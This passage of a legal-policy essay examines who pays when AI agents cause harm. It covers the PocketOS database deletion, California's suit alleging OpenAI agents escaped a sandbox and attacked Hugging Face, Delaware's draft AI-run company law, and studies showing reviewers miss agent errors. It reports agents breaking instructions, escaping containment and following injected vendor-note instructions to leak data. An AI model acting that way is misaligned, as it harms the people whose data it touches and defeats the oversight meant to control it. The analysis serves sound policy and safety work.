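A token that worked only for domains would have protected the database even from an agent that broke every rule, so better human review was not the obvious remedy here. A confirmation step would have helped only if it required a person, because an agent can confirm its own command. Nannini and colleagues recommend limits like the token restriction for agents generally, with access controls outside the AI model.

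"The company should pay" can also be ambiguous. In this case, PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway each controlled part of what went wrong. Brinsa distinguishes between the developer, who designs how the agent behaves, the deployer, who gives it access, and the user, who makes the request. He argues that investigators must work out who could have prevented the harm. That inquiry would be slow and expensive for a car rental firm that had lost its bookings. If PocketOS had to pay its customers first, they would avoid the inquiry, and PocketOS could try to recover the money from the other companies. How much it recovered would depend largely on its contracts.

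### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over an attack that the company's agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents, which should have been confined to a research environment, reached the internet and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. It rejects the description of the AI as "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

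The suit concerns monitoring rather than approval. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it constantly monitored its tests. It allegedly missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks. By its own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

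No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. It said it was adding monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and that the incident had not affected customer data. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets on its own platform.

California alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and most of its complaint is about poor safeguards and misleading statements. It does not argue that OpenAI must pay simply because the agents were OpenAI's. Xinhua reports that the state wants court orders, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would come to $400,000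 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court instead counted every person who received a misleading statement, a million people would mean $2.5 billion for each defendant. The remedies would mainly serve the public, so Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own suit to recover its losses.

The complaint gives some support to the argument for liability without an inquiry into oversight. Bonta has subpoena power, yet he complains that OpenAI answered with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. An injured patient would find it much harder to learn how a company had supervised its agents.

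Florida sued before California did. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced a case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly concealing ChatGPT's risks. The case is also about what a developer knew and told the public.

### The FTC chairman on agents as tools

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is the most prominent official to back this view. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", as Brinsa reports. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

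That last point does not fit PocketOS, whose agent violated its instructions, but Ferguson's conclusion can hold without it. A company that connects unpredictable software to a live database has taken a risk with other people's data, and it makes little difference to those people whether the software followed its instructions.

The FTC's formal position is narrower than Ferguson's remarks, which are not law. In 2024 the agency imposed an order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson dissented, and in December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* quotes a line from the new order, "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses". The FTC would not condemn a tool merely because a customer might use it for fraud. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the agency still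 pursues companies that make false statements about what their AI can do.

Together, the speech and the order put most of the responsibility on whoever directs an agent, and less on a developer that only supplied it. That would help a patient who sues the medical supplier, but not much in a suit against the developer. Ferguson also opposes new laws for now. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. The investigation may show how far Ferguson thinks existing laws reach.

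### Weaker records and companies that can't pay

If human approval is no defense to liability, a company has no reason to pay for approvals that don't prevent harm. It would do better to spend the money on whatever prevents the most harm, which may be longer review, narrower access for the agent, or a slower agent.

Strict liability that applies only to AI can discourage companies from using an agent even where it is safer. A supplier would pay for every injury its agent caused but only for careless mistakes by its pharmacists, so it might keep using pharmacists. Attribution avoids this by applying the same standard to the agent and the pharmacists.

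Either version may also weaken the reason to document human review. In a negligence case, the supplier benefits from a log showing that the pharmacist had nine minutes for her review and could see the original order. If the supplier must pay regardless, the log is no defense against the patient's claim. It could also show prosecutors or shareholders that managers knew her review was inadequate, so a cautious lawyer might advise the supplier to record less.

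Companies would still need records for other purposes. The supplier can't recover from the developer without showing what the agent did, and prosecutors give credit for evidence that a compliance program works. Zweifel-Keegan expects FTC enforcement to require logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. Those logs would have explained the PocketOS deletion well, but they would not show whether a pharmacist had read an order. A legislature that wants evidence of real review should therefore require it directly and not rely on liability to produce it.

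The view's most serious weakness is that some companies can't pay. If a deployer has $300,000 and no insurance, a patient with $8 million in losses will recover less than 4% of that. The company also has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond the $300,000 it can lose. Limited liability usually protects its owners' other assets, and the same would be true of an AI-run company with little money of its own.

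Compulsory insurance is the best reply. Macfarlanes' *The rise of AI agents and the impact on human oversight* compares liability for agents to Britain's treatment of self-driving cars, where manufacturers take on more responsibility as drivers give up control. Under a 2018 British law, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A similar rule for agents would let the patient collect without proving how the pharmacist did her job. An insurer could also demand test results before setting a price, which would give companies back some of their reason to keep records. But insurers, who have a century of data on car accidents, would have to guess how often AI agents fail, and might charge small businesses more than they could afford.

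Insurance also requires someone to buy it. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers software that keeps selling services and paying for its own servers after the record of its owner is lost. He would let the first person to take control of it become its owner, with bounties if nobody volunteers. The software would then have a responsible owner, but a person it had already injured might still have nobody to sue, and few people would volunteer if they had to take on its old debts.

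## The view that capital and records can replace human supervision

Delaware has drafted a law that would let an AI agent run a whole business without routine human supervision if the owner keeps enough money in the business and the agent records what it does. The business would be a new type of entity called an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). It would not need an accounts employee to click "approve", which avoids the risk that a routine approval is mistaken for real review. An injured outsider would depend on the AIC's money for compensation, and a court would use its records to work out what went wrong.

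### Status and design of the draft

The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee to draft rules for testing AI agents in corporate governance. The bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), dates from June 2 and names no sponsor. Its principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, according to the news site Spotlight Delaware. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the bill by November 19, and Clark (2026) still described it as a proposal on December 1 in *Delaware Wants to Let AI Run Companies*. Legislators are likely to take it up in 2027. Because it imposes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

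Every AIC would have a manager and a member. The manager is an AI agent, defined as software that makes decisions and acts on set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The member, the AIC's only owner, chooses the agent and can change how it works. If the AIC loses its agent, the member has 30 days to appoint another and must run the business in the meantime. In principle the member can be a person or a Delaware company, but only companies could apply to the trial program, so the people behind an AIC would already have one layer of limited liability.

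The trial program, called a regulatory sandbox, would last 30 months, and each participant would have to finish its test within 24 months. A committee chaired by the Secretary of State would choose the participants. Applicants could request exemptions from particular state rules and licensing requirements, though the agency that enforces a rule could refuse. State criminal and consumer protection law would still apply, and Delaware can't waive federal law such as the ban on paying for patient referrals. AICs could not be banks, and during the trial they could do business only with organizations.

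Suppose the medical supplier moves its substitution agent into an AIC that sells replacement products to hospitals. A hospital is an organization, so the AIC may deal with it. The patient who receives the product isn't a party to the deal but can still be hurt by it.

### Capital, records and an off switch

The main safeguard is money. The member must make the AIC "adequately capitalized" at the start and keep it that way, which means that the AIC must:

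- be able to stay in business and pay its debts as they fall due;
- have enough capital for the kind of business it does;
- own more than its liabilities, including possible future ones, plus a minimum amount;
- hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to it.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft contains no figure. It allows the AIC to buy insurance but does not require it.

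The agent and the member must also each document every action in a signed record. Software can sign by attaching an electronic symbol. Officials may inspect the records, and the member may read all of them, but nobody has to. The records have the same weakness as the payment agent's summaries, because the software that makes a mistake also writes the record of it.

Records may also be gone by the time someone sues. The participant must keep them for two years after its test ends, but some people with claims against a dissolved AIC have three years to sue after it publishes a notice of dissolution.

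Each applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its agent when the test ends, or earlier if officials suspend or revoke its participation. It must also describe how it would quickly stop unauthorized activity. These requirements resemble the stop button in the EU's AI Act, but that law also requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them. The Delaware draft requires a plan to "test, monitor, assess, and terminate" the innovation, but doesn't require a person to do the monitoring. The committee could fill this gap by making human review a condition of approval. Without that review, people may stop an agent too late to prevent harm, as they would have at PocketOS, where the deletion took about nine seconds.

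Before dealing with a hospital, the AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that the member has a liability shield, that Delaware doesn't endorse the product, when the test will end and where to complain. It would also have to warn the hospital that any dispute must go to the Court of Chancery. It would not have to disclose how much capital it has or how often its agent makes mistakes, unless the committee required it. A cautious hospital could still demand a guarantee from the medical supplier or buy elsewhere, but the patient would get no warning and have no chance to negotiate.

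The hospital would also struggle to learn how the AIC had treated other customers. Records that the state obtains from participants, complaints and investigation results would all be confidential and exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law, though officials could share them with other agencies, use them in enforcement cases and publish test results. Some secrecy is reasonable, because companies won't hand over trade secrets if competitors can then request them. But a list of serious failures would reveal few trade secrets and help hospitals much more than a statement that Delaware doesn't endorse the product.

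### When the member has to pay

Under Section 81-303, as under the ordinary rule for limited liability companies (LLCs), an owner doesn't owe the company's debts merely because it is the owner. The section then adds a protection specific to AICs. If the AIC was adequately capitalized when the agent acted, a court can't make the member pay solely because the AIC was the member's instrument or legal agent. Those are two of the main arguments lawyers use to reach a parent company's money.

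*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the member as shielded "except where it fails to capitalize the company" or uses it for fraud or willful lawbreaking. The text protects owners more than this description suggests, because a member whose AIC is short of capital loses only the extra protection. The patient still has to persuade a court that the AIC was the supplier's instrument or agent.

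Even if the AIC has enough capital, the member is liable if it uses the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The member is also liable if it causes or allows the AIC to do business that the member knows, or should know, is outside the AIC's stated purpose.

The draft defines "willful" unusually broadly, to include a person who "should have known" that the conduct was of a kind the law prohibits. That standard is much closer to carelessness than to the bad faith that a Caremark claim requires. The word "used" is harder to apply. A supplier that set up an AIC to pay kickbacks has clearly used it to break the law, but one that left the agent running and never looked at its payments may not have.

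The rule about the AIC's purpose gives the member a reason to check what kind of business the agent is doing, but not how well the agent does it. Suppose the AIC's stated purpose is selling medical supplies to hospitals and its agent starts lending money to medical practices. A member would notice this from a monthly summary, so one that read nothing would have trouble arguing that it could not have known, and "allowed" seems to cover inaction. But choosing a dangerous substitute is within the AIC's purpose, so this exception does not help the patient.

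The patient may be able to sue the supplier for its own mistakes. Under section 81-302, a member can still be liable under other law for its own conduct, and the protections in section 81-303 apply only to liability based "solely" on ownership, control or agency. If the supplier trained the agent on an outdated list of allergens, it could face an ordinary negligence claim. The patient would have to prove that the supplier was careless, which may be hard if the supplier had little to do with the agent's daily work.

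### Whether the member must top up the AIC after an injury

The duty to keep the AIC adequately capitalized could undermine the liability shield. Suppose the AIC owns $1 million, the minimum is $500,000 and a court awards the patient $8 million. To be adequately capitalized again, the AIC would need more than $8.5 million, so the member would seem to owe it more than $7.5 million. As a creditor, the patient could enforce the member's duty to contribute under Section 81-403.

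On that reading, the shield offers almost no protection against a large claim. But section 81-303 also protects the member from paying the AIC's debts "by way of contribution", and the member can dissolve the AIC at any time. A court would have to decide which provision prevails and whether the duty to top up survives dissolution.

The answer determines whether capital can replace any supervision. Suppose better checks on substitutes would cost $100,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of an $8 million injury from 3% to 1%, preventing an expected $160,000 of harm a year. A member that must top up the AIC has roughly the whole $8 million at stake, so it has good reason to pay for the checks. If it can lose only the $1 million already in the AIC, the checks save it an expected $20,000 a year (2% of $1 million), so it does better to skip them. The member would need at least $5 million at stake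 for the checks to pay for themselves.

Capital can encourage an owner to supervise, but only if the amount reflects the harm the agent could do. A single minimum for every AIC would probably be too high for one that designs logos and too low for one that chooses medical products. Requiring enough capital for the particular business is more flexible, but courts would mostly apply that rule after an accident, when almost any amount looks too small.

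### What the agent is presumed to know and intend

The draft deals more directly with two obstacles to holding a company responsible for its software. Software normally can't be a legal agent, but section 81-301 makes the manager a legal agent of the AIC. Many laws also require knowledge and intent, which section 81-103 supplies through presumptions.

The agent and the AIC are presumed to know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. The agent is also presumed to intend its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

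Suppose an AIC pays the $40,000 for sham consulting to a company that the doctor owns. The agent has the contract and can open the folder where the doctor's reports should be, but the folder is empty. Under section 81-103, the AIC is presumed to know that the doctor delivered nothing. This presumption supplies the knowledge missing from the original example, where the accounts employee honestly believed the invoice.

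The presumption could go too far, because a capable agent can derive a great deal from its data if someone asks it the right question. Perhaps the agent could have identified the sham by comparing five years of referrals with five years of payments, but it had no reason to try. The draft doesn't explain what evidence would rebut the presumption. The rule on intent is also harsh, because it presumes that an agent that carelessly overlooks an obvious danger intended the harm, while a human manager who did the same would be negligent. That might make an AIC harder to insure, since liability policies often exclude intentional harm. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as arguably an entirely new challenge for directors' and officers' insurers.

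These presumptions probably would not decide a federal kickback case, because Delaware can't change what federal prosecutors have to prove. They also don't extend to the member who owns the AIC, so a court that found the AIC knowingly broke Delaware law would still have to decide separately whether the member should pay.

The definition of "willful" makes that decision harder because it depends on what "the person committing the violation" knew or should have known, and the draft can be read to mean either the AIC or the member. If it means the AIC, the agent's presumed knowledge could make the violation willful, and the patient or the state would only have to show that the member used the AIC to commit it. If it means the member, someone has to prove what the member should have known.

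### A duty of care with almost nobody to enforce it

Section 81-405 is one sentence long: "The member owes the AIC fiduciary duties of loyalty and care." This is more than Delaware law usually requires of an owner, since a parent company normally owes no such duties to a healthy, wholly owned subsidiary.

These duties arguably include oversight. Delaware courts derived the duty of oversight from the duty of loyalty, for both officers and directors. Section 81-105 lets general legal principles fill gaps in the draft unless they are inconsistent with it. The member also has the powers oversight requires, since it can read every record and change the agent.

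Caremark has never required routine supervision, and a member could comply by arranging for an independent system to report unusual transactions. This answers the best argument on the other side, which is that the whole purpose of an AIC is to operate without routine human supervision. A member that deliberately arranged never to hear about illegal payments would be hard to excuse on any reading of loyalty.

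The member may be able to weaken the duty anyway, because it writes the operating agreement that governs its own duties. The draft does not list the duties of loyalty and care among the things the agreement can't change. But the agreement can't excuse liability for bad faith, intentional misconduct or willful violations of law. So it could probably excuse the member's ordinary carelessness, much as a corporation's charter can for directors.

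Enforcement is a bigger problem. An AIC has no outside shareholders to bring a derivative suit, and under section 81-702 "only the member" may sue in the AIC's name, so the member would have to sue itself. Creditors can enforce the member's duty to contribute capital, but the draft gives them no right to enforce the member's duties of loyalty and care.

None of the ways around this is reliable. If the member sells the AIC, the buyer could sue the former owner in the AIC's name, as Segway sued its former president. But the draft makes the buyer liable for all the seller's obligations, which could complicate the claim. The Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver, an outsider who winds up a dissolved company, and the receiver might try to sue the old member for the creditors' benefit, but the member would have an obvious defense under Section 81-702.

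The duties might matter more in a dispute over reimbursement. Under section 81-704, an AIC must reimburse its member for spending on lawsuits the member faces as a member, unless the liability arises from a breach of the member's duties of loyalty or care. Suppose a hospital sues the supplier over the AIC's conduct, and the supplier asks the AIC, which has almost no assets, to cover its costs. Other creditors would want to show that the supplier had breached its duty by ignoring the agent's records. A dispute like that might be the first to require a Delaware judge to rule on oversight of an AIC.

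Section 81-601 gives outsiders a more direct remedy. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the AIC for cause, which includes lacking capital, acting outside its purpose or acting unlawfully. The causes listed for a creditor's petition don't include poor supervision, although the list isn't exhaustive. The court may order something less drastic than dissolution. Officials running the trial can also suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved without going to court. These powers could stop a dangerous agent, but only if somebody discovers the danger.

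Dissolving the AIC doesn't compensate the patient either. The AIC has to settle its debts before it returns anything to the member. Its annual tax is only $1,000, but if the AIC is insolvent, Delaware collects that tax before anyone else is paid.

The medical supplier's own board would still owe the supplier a duty of oversight. If the AIC's unlawful sales threatened the supplier's business, the supplier's shareholders could bring an ordinary Caremark claim. They may lose that protection if the supplier owns the AIC through an LLC that exists only to hold it, because Delaware lets LLCs eliminate fiduciary duties by contract.

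### The case for giving agents a legal form

Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai, set out the main case for the AIC in *Fortune* in July. They think prohibiting AI-run businesses won't work. Nay co-wrote a 2023 article arguing that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an agent from running a company alone. If the United States offers no lawful way to run such businesses, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. A legal entity would be a known target for lawsuits, with money behind it and records of what it did.

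Some of this is already happening. Quinn describes a San Francisco shop, launched in April 2026 as an experiment, where an AI agent hires the staff and decides on stock and prices. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the bill, said Morgan Stanley was giving agents access to stock trading platforms. He argued that no one is clearly accountable when agents' transactions go wrong.

That argument for the AIC is weak, at least when a known company uses the agent. Nobody doubted which company had to answer for Air Canada's chatbot. If the medical supplier runs its own agent, an injured patient knows whom to sue, and moving the agent into an AIC would give the patient a poorer defendant. Callahan's point is stronger for agents with no identifiable owner, but people who release agents anonymously seem unlikely to apply to a state committee, disclose their names and deposit capital.

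The AIC looks better compared with an ordinary LLC, which the supplier could use for its agent today. Zeberkiewicz makes this comparison, telling Spotlight Delaware that people form any LLC so that its owners "are not automatically liable" for its debts.

| | The supplier runs the agent itself | The supplier puts the agent in an LLC | The supplier forms an AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose money can the patient normally reach? | The supplier's | The LLC's | The AIC's, and perhaps the supplier's top-up |
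| Does Delaware company law set minimum capital? | No | No | Yes, at a level the Secretary of State chooses |
| Must the agent record every action? | No | No | Yes |
| Must the state approve the arrangement? | No | No | Yes |

The AIC therefore improves on an LLC with $5,000 in the bank, but the patient is usually better off if the supplier runs the agent itself. Supporters would have a better case if they could show that businesses already use thinly funded LLCs to run agents. The supplier can also keep using an LLC once the AIC is available, and would accept capital requirements and inspections only if it wanted the extra protection, a waiver of some state rule or legal certainty.

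The trial is the most reasonable part of the proposal. It excludes individual customers, ends on a fixed date and lets officials shut an AIC down. But Zeberkiewicz said that an AIC could do anything a company can do. When asked about a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled, said "fair enough", and added that he didn't believe a company would do that. Under the draft, refusing such a plan would be up to the committee.

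Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also promise that legislators will have "a full record" when they decide what to do next, but the timetable may not allow it. The law would expire 36 months after enactment, while the committee's final report isn't due until six months after the last test ends. If tests continued to the end of the program, the report would be due after the law expired. The committee may publish interim results but doesn't have to.

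### The critics and Norm Ai's role

Critics disagree about whether the shield would protect owners too much or too little. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the AIC would give owners the protection its supporters intend. The duty to top up capital and the broad definition of "willful" are reasons to share that doubt. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the shield looks too generous and lacks a well-developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Both could be right, since an unclear shield may leave a careful owner liable in one case and protect a careless one in another.

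The Innovation Attorney asks whether another state's judges would respect the shield when a resident of that state is hurt. It also suggests that the activity log, which is meant to support the shield, could defeat it. A log showing many payments for missing reports would be good evidence that the member should have known about them.

James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware Governor Matt Meyer on October 26, arguing that the plan would help human owners escape responsibility for reckless or harmful acts by their AI. He requested documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. According to TechSpot, he warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), a French summary of an Ars Technica report, adds that Comer feared companies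 were using state AI initiatives to shape regulation against their competitors. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

Comer's claim about escaping responsibility is too sweeping, because the draft keeps criminal law in force and makes owners liable in some cases where they should have known. The concern about industry influence has more support. The *Fortune* article discloses that Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. The Innovation Attorney explains that Norm Ai sells a supervisory AI system that checks each action an agent takes against the agent's authority and keeps a record. A law requiring a signed record of every action would create customers for that kind of product.

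The draft doesn't require anyone to buy a compliance system. The Innovation Attorney goes too far in claiming that an agent's contract would bind the AIC only if such a system could prove the agent's authority, because the draft contains no such rule. A company that builds these systems may know better than most lawyers what an agent can record, but it has a commercial reason to favor automated records over human reviewers and to think records from software like its own are good enough.

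Delaware also has a financial interest. Taxes and fees from companies registered there bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has called a new type of entity "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". As Secretary of State, she would chair the committee that admits participants, appoint two of its ten voting members and set the minimum capital. A low minimum would attract more companies but leave less money for anyone their agents injured. An independent body could set the minimum instead, based on the harm each agent might do.

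## Whether human reviewers can catch an agent's errors

It is unfair to blame a reviewer for missing an error that nobody in her position could have caught, so the disagreement over what the law should demand is partly about how many errors reviewers can catch. If people with enough time and information usually catch an agent's errors, the law can reasonably require companies to give them both. If people miss most errors even then, a duty to review mainly determines who is blamed, and it would make more sense to have the company pay for the harm, restrict the agent or have other software check it.

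Recent experiments suggest that reviewers miss many errors, but how many varies widely with what they see, how many requests they face and how well they know the work.

### Automation bias, lost vigilance and lost skill

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too much, leads to what *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes as errors of commission and errors of omission. An accounts employee makes an error of commission if she approves a payment because the agent proposed it, even though the contract in front of her shows that the payment is wrong. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a sham contract because the agent didn't flag it.

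Even a reviewer who distrusts the machine can lose vigilance. Errors are rare, so her attention drifts, and she isn't looking closely when one appears. Loss of skill takes longer. People who stop doing a job themselves forget how to do it, until they can no longer tell good work from bad.

Psychologists studied these problems long before AI agents existed. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covered aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), it traced overreliance to limited attention and found that people were especially likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot else to think about.

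People do not always defer to machines. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter used experts doing tasks that matched their work. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue samples with AI advice. Wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and correct advice led them to fix 29 mistakes. Time pressure did not make the harmful reversals more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

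### What reviewers catch in experiments

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the information on a reviewer's screen matters. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the invoice totals, but hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the auditor the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

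They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
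| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two screens could be chance, but the overall pattern is clear. Reviewers with the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, largely because they couldn't see what was wrong. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter. Reviewers at work would probably do worse, because unsafe requests are much rarer there than in this experiment and people pay less attention when they expect nothing to be wrong.

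*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave people more time and more realistic tasks. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch, and participants knew that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

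In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but it was often the wrong kind. For example, one program added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five attempts, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it. A court that looked only for signs of effort would find them in nearly all of these attempts, including most of those that failed.

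Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company can't assume that someone who uses agents every day is good at checking their work.

The largest experiment produced the lowest detection rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

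Anthropic sells the checker and published these figures when it made the checker the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the checker would have blocked in the experiment, and a checker that blocks too much will also catch more dangerous commands. The drop from 17% to 5% looks like lost vigilance, although people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Even so, such a low detection rate for clearly dangerous commands is bad news for anyone who relies on approval of each action. The rate is close to the 15% in the medical supplier's invented example.

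A clearer display of an agent's work may not make reviewers much better at judging it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new display and tested it with 12 people. With the new display, the participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

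Supervision has worked better when people were involved while the agent worked. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people could step in at each decision, and they noticed errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs when they supervised an agent. They often avoided these designs by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This caution is useful for one purchase but less practical for a company that wants its agent to finish 1,000 tasks a day.

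### How often users approve

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off, and 62% of users have bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are direct instructions to the computer. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

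OpenAI describes similar behavior among users of its coding agent, Codex. Some turn off every limit, while others approve commands they don't fully understand. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command that begins with the word "python", which lets the agent run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

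These figures suggest that much approval is nominal, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it. Suppose 30 of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the dangerous ones on average.

Most requests are probably harmless. Latent Space reports that another Anthropic study looked at millions of agent actions and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Users also refuse more often when the decision is larger. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, though a rejection may just mean that the user wants something different.

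Users who turn off approvals may still be supervising the agent. Blockchain News reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this exceeds 40% by the time they have used it 750 times. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stopping it when necessary. The Decoder, however, concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

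Changes in reviewers' approval rates over time can reveal more than a single rate. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code for open-source projects. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents may have improved. Even in the later half, almost two-thirds of reviews did not end in approval.

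*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly notes that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and not only from growing trust. Planting errors in the agent's work can reveal which explanation applies when records of clicks can't.

### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies can't solve this problem just by finding better reviewers, because supervising agents makes people worse at supervising. They say users are overloaded because they have to do their own work while supervising an agent that produces plans, actions and explanations faster than they can read them. Users then resort to shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says. Because they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skills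 they need to recognize mistakes, and newcomers may never learn those skills.

Training could make this worse. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems, so if tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, developers may end up training agents to write more of them. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not something they have observed.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend changes by developers and deployers. Developers could have reviewers record their own judgment first, as Htin also suggests, make the agent stop before consequential steps, and group related actions so that people can review them together. Deployers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work without AI, and drop targets that reward volume. Deployers should also not assign reviews to anyone who benefits from an approval. Mitchell and colleagues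 support planting errors too, and suggest that a missed one should trigger a break or retraining. But they warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

They answer three objections:

- People will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that they have to authorize while it works, and its abilities are changing faster than people can adjust.
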